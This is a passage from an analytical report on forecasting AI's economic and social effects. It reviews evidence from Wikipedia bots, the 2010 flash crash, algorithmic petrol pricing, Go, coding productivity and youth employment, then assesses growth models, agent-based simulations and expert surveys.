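Geiger and Halfaker classified bots' reverts in seven language editions of Wikipedia, using the notes that bots leave with each edit. On the English Wikipedia, about 45% were repairs of this sort and another 49% updated links between languages. They estimated that about 0.5% of reverts between bots, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

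Some of the conflicts between Wikipedia bots were real. One bot kept writing links to mathematicians in a long form and another kept shortening them from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016 a bot with a bug kept deleting references that another bot restored, 396 times in all, although the two bots' developers agreed completely about what should happen. Wikipedians had already spotted and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, which the two researchers attributed partly to the site's rules. Under those rules, a committee has to approve each bot's task, and its operator has to answer complaints about it. Few of the places where companies now use AI agents have such a committee.

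Counting reverts also leaves out what may be the bots' most important long-run effect, which is on the number of editors. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia fell by more than a third between 2007 and 2013. In a 2013 paper, Halfaker, Geiger and others blamed this partly on bots and semi-automatic tools that were good at removing vandalism but also removed many newcomers' first good-faith edits. Newcomers whose edits were removed this way were less likely to stay. The tools did what their makers wanted, but years later Wikipedia had fewer experienced editors as a result.

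### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Automated trading has had much faster effects. According to the two American regulators that investigated the flash crash, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 pm. These contracts are bets on the level of the whole stock market. The company used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of price.

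High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the total trading volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and prices fell further. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Meanwhile, some shares in well-known companies sold for a cent.

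People still argue over the cause of the crash. The exchange disputed that one large order could have done so much. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had helped push prices down, and he later pleaded guilty. If his orders mattered, deliberate misuse contributed to the crash. High-frequency firms' programs made the crash worse, but a study of the trading records by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms had not set it off and had traded much as they had on the days before.

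In July 2009, nine months before the flash crash of May 2010, the mathematician Paul Wilmott warned in the *New York Times* that the popularity of high-frequency trading might increasingly destabilise the market. He compared it to the automatic selling that had deepened the crash of 1987. He identified the mechanism but gave no date, size or probability, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves.

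The most lasting effect of the 2010 crash was a change in the rules. Regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 of these pauses, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. Someone who predicted the crash perfectly would also have had to predict the regulators' response and its side effects.

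### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing software is a better case of a slow and lasting effect. From about 2017, German petrol stations could buy programs that set prices by learning from sales and from what competitors did. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the results. Stations must report every price change to a public database, but no list shows which ones bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose behaviour had changed abruptly, for example by changing prices more often or reacting faster to a rival.

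Their 2020 working paper found that stations with no nearby competitor earned no higher margin after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of eight cents a litre, that would be an increase of a little over two cents. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

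The evidence is weakened because Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from behaviour, and because station owners who expected higher margins may have been keener to adopt the software. To address the second problem, they used decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters, which depend less on local conditions. The version published in 2024 keeps the main finding that margins rise only if all the local competitors adopt.

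The competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke forecast this effect in *Virtual Competition* (2016), where they argued that pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The economist Ulrich Schwalbe concluded in 2018 that such coordination would be much harder for algorithms than the lawyers supposed. So far the German evidence favours the lawyers, who had no measurements and reasoned from incentives. They knew how few firms a market must have before competitors start watching each other, and that programs can monitor competitors better than people can.

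The software was also non-adversarial in the sense used here. It served the stations, which were its users, and drivers paid for it.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Some of the surprises were good. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. To study the effect on human play, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) compared 5.8 million moves made by professionals from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have made. The quality of human moves had hardly changed for decades, but it rose clearly after 2016. Players also more often made moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be good.

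A program gave the marks, and players who memorise one program's usual openings will score well with another program trained in a similar way, whether or not they understand the moves. Shin and colleagues found that the gains went beyond copying. The problem is minor in a game anyway, because the programs' wins are evidence that they judge moves well. It would be much more serious in a field such as law or politics, where no final score shows who was right.

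Well-known forecasts about computer Go were mostly about when a computer would first win, and some were far too cautious. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer. The effect on players was probably easier to predict. The world chess champion had lost to a computer in 1997, and by 2016 every serious chess player trained with programs, so a forecaster who expected Go to follow chess would have been roughly right. That forecaster would not have known from chess that Lee Sedol would retire in 2019, saying that even the best human could not beat AI.

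Shin and colleagues could compare only the years before and after the programs became available. Nearly every professional soon had access to them, so there was no comparison group without them.

### More code and hardly any more use of it

Researchers who study office work face the same difficulty. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many developers who had not visibly adopted AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year.

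One study compared three kinds of tool, from programs that complete a line of code as someone types to agents that work alone on an assigned task. The amount of raw code grew to about 17 times its earlier level, but the increases were smaller at each later stage. Developers who used all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to a project), worked on 50% more projects, and put out 30% more releases (finished versions for other people to use).

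Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that one stage of the work combines code x and human review h with equal weight, so that output is (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Both start at 1. If the code increases by 180%, to 2.8, and review stays the same, output rises by 24%. With an unlimited supply of code, it would rise by 26%.

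Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

The idea that a chain of work is limited by its slowest human step is much older than these tools. The economist Michael Kremer published a version in 1993, and Demirer and colleagues call the fall-off a prediction of the theory. The theory did predict the direction, but Demirer and colleagues got the size from the data, so nobody could have used the theory in 2021 to predict the 30% figure.

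Experts did make forecasts for one smaller study. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Economists predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers still thought afterwards that it had saved them time. The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones are much better, so its result is no guide to 2026. It is still a reason to be cautious about forecasts, because the experts got even the direction of the effect wrong on a question that the trial settled within months.

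### Young workers

The dispute over young people's jobs matters most for the long run, and it shows how hard it is to find a cause even with millions of records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

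Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Like the invented accountant's practice, firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young people's employment fell most where people use AI to do a task outright, and did not fall where they mainly use it to help with one. Overall employment held up, consistent with the Danish and American studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that found no clear effect on total employment.

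Others blame the fall in junior hiring on working from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach new graduates they rarely see, so experienced applicants become relatively more attractive. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77). Considered separately, high exposure to either home working or AI predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to occupations with much lower exposure. When Lambert and Schindler included both in one calculation, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable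 from zero.

The timing partly supports this explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT existed. The New York Fed found that the rise in young graduates' unemployment came before AI had spread widely. A working paper by Joshua Mask of Temple University (2026) finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

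Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the later fall was not merely a return to normal, because the relative position of exposed jobs in November 2022 was about where it had been before the pandemic. They add that the gap continued to widen through mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. When they accounted for home working, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points.

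Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, reducing the gap to 9.1 points. Adding home working and interest rates reduces it to 8.0, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be best at what people learn from books, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. Further calculations on the same data will not show which explanation is right.

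The same measure of home working nearly eliminates AI's effect in one study and hardly changes it in the other, but the studies count different things. One counts young people on the payroll, mostly at larger American firms, and the other measures the junior share of new hires in four countries. A firm that cuts hiring at all levels can lose young workers while the junior share of its new hires stays the same. Home working and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could hand over on a screen, which made the tasks easier to give to AI later. If so, the decline can't be cleanly divided between the two causes.

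Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Their data do show a gap, and AI is a plausible partial cause.

Earlier forecasts did not point to these workers. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They gave accountants 94% and software developers 4%, and thought that jobs needing more education were generally safer. Young software developers are now often cited as workers in trouble. Their decline had already begun when Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

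Employers have trouble predicting even their own hiring. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that American employers surveyed in the autumn expected to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the year before, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

### What a trial cannot measure

Some of these disputes would end if researchers could assign AI at random, as Ju and Aral did. Random assignment ensures that the people who get AI and the people who don't are otherwise alike. This works well for testing whether an AI partner helps someone write an advertisement. But even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer about society-wide effects, because some people's use of AI also affects everyone else.

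Suppose 100 people apply for 50 equally good jobs, and researchers give ten of them an AI system that writes excellent applications. Eight of the ten get jobs. The other 90 people share the remaining 42 jobs, so 47% of them succeed. The researchers report that AI raises the chance of getting a job by 33 percentage points. If everyone then gets the system, there are still only 50 jobs, so each person's chance is 50%, as it was before AI.

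Let Y(1, p) be the average outcome for people with AI when a share p of society has it, and Y(0, p) the average for people without it. A trial measures Y(1, p) − Y(0, p), usually with p close to zero. If everyone adopts AI, the average outcome in society changes by Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The two quantities are equal if nobody's outcome depends on whether others have the technology. That is a reasonable assumption for spectacles, but not for AI that helps people compete for jobs.

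A trial can also miss a harm. Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised a petrol station's margins only where its competitor had the software too. If they had run a trial that gave it to one station in each pair, they would have found no effect on margins and might have called the software harmless.

Researchers can measure some of this by randomising whole places. The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young graduates look for work. Across 235 local labour markets, they varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help, from none to all. They could then compare job seekers who got no help in towns where many others did with those in towns where nobody did. The programme helped those who took part, partly at the expense of those who did not, and the gains had largely disappeared within a year.

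This would be hard to repeat for AI. A counselling office serves one town, but an AI company's customers can be anywhere, and firms in a town without AI would still compete with firms that had it. People may also refuse to go without AI. When METR repeated its trial with newer tools, some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, which made the results unreliable.

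Comparing occupations has a similar flaw. If 100 graduates who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the number of young people in exposed jobs falls by 100 and the number in other jobs rises by 100, so the gap widens although nobody is out of work. Such shifts may account for part of the 19%. Young workers' total employment in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. But employment in every older group grew, by up to 11%, so the young still fell behind. Payroll records can't be used to determine how many of them would have had jobs without AI.

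Trials are also short. A six-month study of German petrol stations would have ended before margins started to rise, and a three-week test of Wikipedia's vandalism bots in 2007 would not have shown a shortage of experienced editors. But in longer studies of AI, the model under test will be obsolete before the results come out.

A trial takes place before the institutions around it have adjusted to the technology being tested. An accounting practice that stops training juniors can still hire experienced accountants trained by its competitors, so a trial there would correctly record a saving. If every practice did the same, experienced accountants would become scarce about ten years later. Their salaries would then rise, and universities or the profession might start training people in some new way. Estimating how bad the shortage would get requires a model based on assumptions about how firms,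 students and wages respond to one another.

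## Economic models and social simulations

Most economic models of AI and work divide jobs into tasks. An accountant, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers, checks tax returns and calms clients whose businesses are failing. In these models, a firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) traces this approach to a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira. When machines get cheaper, people lose some tasks to them. But the firm's costs also fall, so it may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks, as happened with bank tellers.

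### Multiplying two numbers

As long as AI's effects are small, the gain to the economy is roughly the share of work affected times the average cost saving on that work. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could help with tasks making up about 20% of the economy, and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%. Since labour is a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving on these tasks is about 14.4%.

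The gain in total factor productivity is then 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu thought this estimate was probably too high because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he lowered it to about 0.5%.

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first row is his estimate and the others are illustrations.

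| Assumption | Share of work affected | Cost saved on it | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI wherever it could help | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI also gets faster every year | 20% | 36% | 7.3% |
| AI can also help with twice as much work | 40% | 36% | 15% |

The third row relies on *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by 8%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 73 with it would take 73 × 0.92¹⁰, or about 32 minutes, with models from ten years later. The multiplication rule is an approximation for small changes, so the last two rows are rough estimates.

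Newer evidence has superseded some of Acemoglu's inputs. His 23% came from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of camera systems with the cost of workers who inspect things by eye. His estimate of the savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs from the available studies and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors with newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

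Replacing Acemoglu's 27% with the most impressive recent number would be a mistake, though, because the saving that matters is on finished work, and in Demirer and colleagues' data finished releases grew far less than code did. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, productivity could keep growing faster for decades, and an estimate based on a one-time saving on existing tasks would miss most of the gain.

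### The slowest task sets the pace

Economists call tasks complements when more of one is a poor substitute for another, as with writing code and reviewing it. They call the tasks that hold back the others bottlenecks or weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of American growth on this idea. Total output in the model is limited by the remaining tasks even when the output of most tasks is unlimited.

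The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose σ is 0.5, a common choice, and AI multiplies the output of a share s of tasks by m while the output of the other tasks stays the same. Total output then grows by a factor of 1 / (s/m + 1 − s). If software made up 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2% (a factor of 1/0.98).

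| Share of tasks AI does | AI does ten times as much of them | AI does unlimited amounts of them | Unlimited amounts, and people move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In the last column, people whose tasks AI has taken over spread out across the remaining tasks, which relieves the bottleneck. The figures in this column are an upper limit, because retraining for different work takes time.

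The table also shows that the effects can be large despite a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the last weak link and argues that even if AI automates 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight would prevent runaway growth. That may be right, but with these numbers the ceiling on output is still at least 100 times today's level. A society that rich would be very different from ours, even without runaway growth.

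The effect on output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 1, a thousandfold increase in half of all tasks would raise output about 32 times, but if it were 0.5, output would only about double. Economists such as Demirer and colleagues have estimated σ at below 1, but from changes much smaller than a thousandfold. Firms that could do half of their tasks almost for free would probably redesign their work to use less of the other half, and there are no past data on how far they could go.

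Weak links may also make AI dangerous before it delivers most of its economic gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if every link is essential, someone can do great damage by breaking just one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system. Such misuse requires AI that is good at one thing, while most of the economic gains require AI that is good at nearly everything.

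### Lessons from seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They found that a firm that replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same gains nothing at first. It gains afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. After fifty years, the machine's productivity relative to a person's has more than quadrupled. Without further automation after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon leaves out most of this gain.

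These numbers are shaky because nobody recorded which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this, and they call the measurement "heroic." Their paper is a draft, and they warn that the figures may change.

They then project the model forward in two ways. If automation continues as it has across the private sector, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real, but growth would be extremely fast before that point. The two projections use the same equations and differ in which part of the past they are based on, so the choice of reference class matters as much here as it did for forecasts by analogy.

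Neither projection satisfies people who expect AI to take over most work soon. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the faster projection at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

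### When AI can do every task

Other economists assume that AI will eventually be able to do all human work, and ask what happens to wages on the way. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines steadily become able to do harder tasks, and people do the rest. The paper's four scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks are, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains.

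| Scenario | What AI takes over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise throughout |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones stays | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

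Wages collapse before AI can do everything, at a point we can calculate from the starting figures. The economy begins with 4.6 units of capital for every unit of labour, so people supply 1/5.6, or about 18%, of the total. Once AI can do more than 82% of tasks, the remaining tasks can't employ everyone. Some people have to do work that machines could do, and competition pulls all wages down to what a machine would cost. If the stock of machines had not grown, wages would be about 64% lower than at the start, even though almost a fifth of tasks still needed a person. More capital raises the threshold, to 90% with nine units per unit of labour, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

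Output grows by about 2% a year in the business-as-usual scenario and by 18% in the baseline AGI scenario after the take-off. The 18% comes from the formula (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18, where 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces each year, 0.04 measures people's impatience, 0.1 is the share of capital that wears out, and 2 reflects how much people dislike uneven consumption. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 instead, growth would be 8%. Over thirty years, the economy would grow about 140-fold at 18% and tenfold at 8%, so the result depends heavily on an assumption that few readers would notice.

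Workers fare worse when land or minerals are scarce. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a fixed resource earns a tenth of all income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people. They also consider jobs that society might reserve for humans, such as priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after AI can do everything.

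### Being paid what a computer would cost

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where such an economy ends up. He assumes AI will be able to do all work with some finite amount of computing power, and computing power will grow without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

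A worker is then worth the computing power she saves. If AI could do her job with a thousand units of computing, no employer would pay her more than those units cost. Output grows as fast as computing does, but wages stop growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. His proof imagines some of the workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they used to. He accepts that the proof fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy. His result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy before AI has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that make their labour scarce and valuable, and end up earning exactly what they could have produced without any machines.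 Korinek and Suh's result better describes workers today.

By his figures, the long run could be decades away. If a brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, eight billion brains do 8 × 10²⁵, while he puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Computing would have to grow about 700,000-fold before labour's share had to fall below 10% under his formula. That takes about 20 years if computing doubles every year and 40 if it doubles every two years. It would take longer if brains do more operations than this, and less time if AI can do the same work with less computing than a brain.

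The conclusion also depends on AI being able to do every essential task. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour would keep its role if even one essential physical task could never be automated. Some physical tasks may still need human workers throughout the thirty years that matter here, though it is hard to think of one that always will.

### From chips to growth

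*GATE* (2025) describes a model built by Epoch AI that starts from investment in AI. Money buys chips and research, which allow larger AI systems to do more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. Users can change the assumptions on a website and see the results at once.

The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that the model's default settings give growth of roughly 30% a year. Epoch AI then made the model more conservative by adding uncertain investors, research benefits that investors can't capture, and displaced workers who don't easily find new tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth still reached 12% once AI did 40% of tasks.

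The default settings also assume that the world immediately devotes 20% of its output to AI investment, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic in *Announcing GATE*. The model leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth, and it overstates growth by assuming that software can do physical work without robots. Its makers recommend it for finding general patterns, and Epoch AI warns that its numbers are much less reliable.

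### Where the gap comes from

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, while in the most dramatic models growth reaches 18% or more. Three assumptions account for most of this gap.

The models differ on how much work AI will be able to do, and by when. Acemoglu estimates 4.6% within ten years, while Korinek and Suh's baseline assumes all of it within twenty. The models also differ on how much the remaining human tasks limit the gains from automating the rest. This matters less as AI approaches full automation and not at all once no human tasks are left, which is why growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model only when AI removes the last weak links.

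The third is whether AI speeds up its own improvement. In Restrepo's model, computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, so growth doesn't explode even when AI does all the science. In Jones and Tonetti's, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that such a loop keeps accelerating only if AI becomes cheaper to run as well as more capable, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed. The set of tasks that only human researchers can do also has to shrink quickly enough, or those tasks will limit the rate of progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

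Forecasters can collect evidence on all three, for example by recording each year which research tasks people still have to do. That would narrow the range faster than building another model with the same unknowns.

### What the equations leave out

None of these models contains an AI system that resists its owners, so they fit the assumption of non-adversarial AI without any change. They are much less informative about the rest of society. In GATE, an all-powerful planner decides how much to invest to make the average person as well off as possible. The model has no rival companies and doesn't calculate wages or prices. Nobody in it can gain power over anybody else, so it could not show gradual disempowerment even if that were certain to happen.

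The other models distinguish workers from owners, but not voters from governments. If nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers, it matters a great deal whether the owner is a pension fund with millions of members or a few families. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income or treating computing power as a public resource. His equations hold whether or not a government does either, so they can't be used to predict what it will choose.

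These models also leave out values. They add up what people buy, on the assumption that people want it. Acemoglu is an exception, since he points out that AI can create work with negative social value, such as designing ways to manipulate people online. Such work would raise measured output while making people worse off. Because all these models hold the basic tasks of an economy fixed, they can't represent people who come to want different things after twenty years of living with AI.

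### Simulated people who follow rules

Agent-based models can include some of what these equations leave out. The modeller writes rules for many simulated people or firms, lets them interact and watches what happens. Granovetter's crowd is a very simple example. In another, published in 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board to represent two groups of residents. He moved a coin if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even when the rule let coins stay where they were in a local minority, the board usually ended up sharply divided.

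Models that simulate many individuals can represent things that a model of one average person can't, such as rumours, panics and neighbourhoods. The difficulty is choosing the rules that the simulated people follow. Suppose we want to know how scarce experienced accountants will be after firms stop training juniors. If students choose subjects based on current salaries, a shortage raises salaries, too many students enrol, and several years later there is a glut, which causes the next shortage. If students look ahead and expect the glut, the swings are much smaller. A modeller could defend either rule, and both might fit the data from before AI equally well.

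Some agent-based models have done well when tested. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues (2023) built a model of Austria with as many households and firms as the real country. Over periods of up to three years, it forecast the economy about as well as standard methods did. But conditional forecasts often can't be tested. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London used an agent-based model to estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of covid if nobody did anything about it. The country went into lockdown a week later, so the estimate couldn't be checked against what happened.

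### Simulated people built on language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models as the actors. The modeller describes a person in words and asks the model what that person would do, instead of writing every rule by hand. In an early demonstration, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 such characters in a simulated village and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and five of the twelve invited came. Their behaviour was plausible, but it was not evidence that real villagers would behave the same way.

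Park and colleagues (2024) later ran a much better test. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The simulated versions matched people's first answers about 69% of the time, while people's own second answers matched their first about 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the 85% that news reports usually quote. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71% on this scale. The interview-based versions did worse in games with real money than on the survey.

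The researchers also repeated five published experiments. The same four of the five effects appeared among the participants and among their simulated versions. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) similarly found that a language model's predictions of the effects in 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The model did just as well on studies that were unpublished when it was trained, but it tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

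Simulations of individuals look much weaker when measured by correlation rather than agreement. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answers and the twin's. High agreement and low correlation can easily occur together. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 90% of the time but doesn't identify who will answer no.

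The twins' answers also varied less than people's. This is a serious defect in a simulation of a society, because how much people differ can decide the outcome, as it did in Granovetter's crowd. A simulation that represented the average person accurately could still fail to predict a riot.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed these simulations in 2025 and concluded that researchers had largely ignored old debates about how to test agent-based models. Many had only checked whether the characters behaved believably. Language models are very good at producing believable text, so this test is close to worthless. Larooij and Törnberg also argued that language models make it even harder to tell why a simulation produces its results. A modeller can change one of Schelling's rules and see what difference it makes, but nobody can inspect the rules that a language model follows.

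The same two researchers later built such a simulation, with 500 simulated users on a bare social network with no algorithm choosing what they saw. The users still sorted themselves into like-minded groups, and a few of them got most of the attention. Of six proposed remedies, most helped only slightly, and some improved one problem but worsened another. This is a reasonable use of the method because it shows that the pattern can arise in the simulation without such an algorithm. The result may not hold for people, because the language model had learned from years of text written on social networks that did have algorithms.

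### Societies that do not exist yet

The 2026 experiments that Großmann describes study language models as AI agents, not as stand-ins for people, so nobody has to ask whether they resemble people. In their study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues observed the behavior of AI agents directly, at least for the models they used. For a society of people and AI systems, this seems a more promising line of work than simulating people alone, because researchers can use actual AI systems for the AI part of that society.

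But these are the agents of 2026, and the forecast concerns those of 2040 or 2056, which may react quite differently to one another. Lucas's critique also applies to the simulated people, because Park's participants had grown up without AI when they answered. Nobody can check a simulation of a society with mature AI agents, because no data on such a society exist.

The method is hard to test on an earlier technology. A researcher could describe the United States of 1995 to a set of simulated people, introduce the internet and compare the result with 2015, but the language model was trained on text about those twenty years and might reproduce what happened instead of predicting it. Researchers can avoid this by training a model only on text from before a certain date, but an early date leaves much less text and therefore a worse model, while a recent one leaves only a year or two of later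 events to test it on.

Researchers can still test simulations by predicting small events. For example, before a town council gives a software agent a month's trial, they could simulate the month, publish the result and later compare it with what the clerks and residents did. If a simulation predicted fifty such trials correctly, the council would have good reason to consult it about the next one. The council would have far less reason to trust its forecast of the town thirty years ahead, because the clerks, the residents and the software will all be different by then.

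## Expert panels and the choice of disciplines

A forecaster can ask people who study the economy or AI what they expect, rather than simulate a society. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed survey of this kind. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group whose chief scientist is Tetlock. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took people about eight hours.

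Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people can.

- Slow: AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
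- Rapid: AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and turns years of research into months or days.

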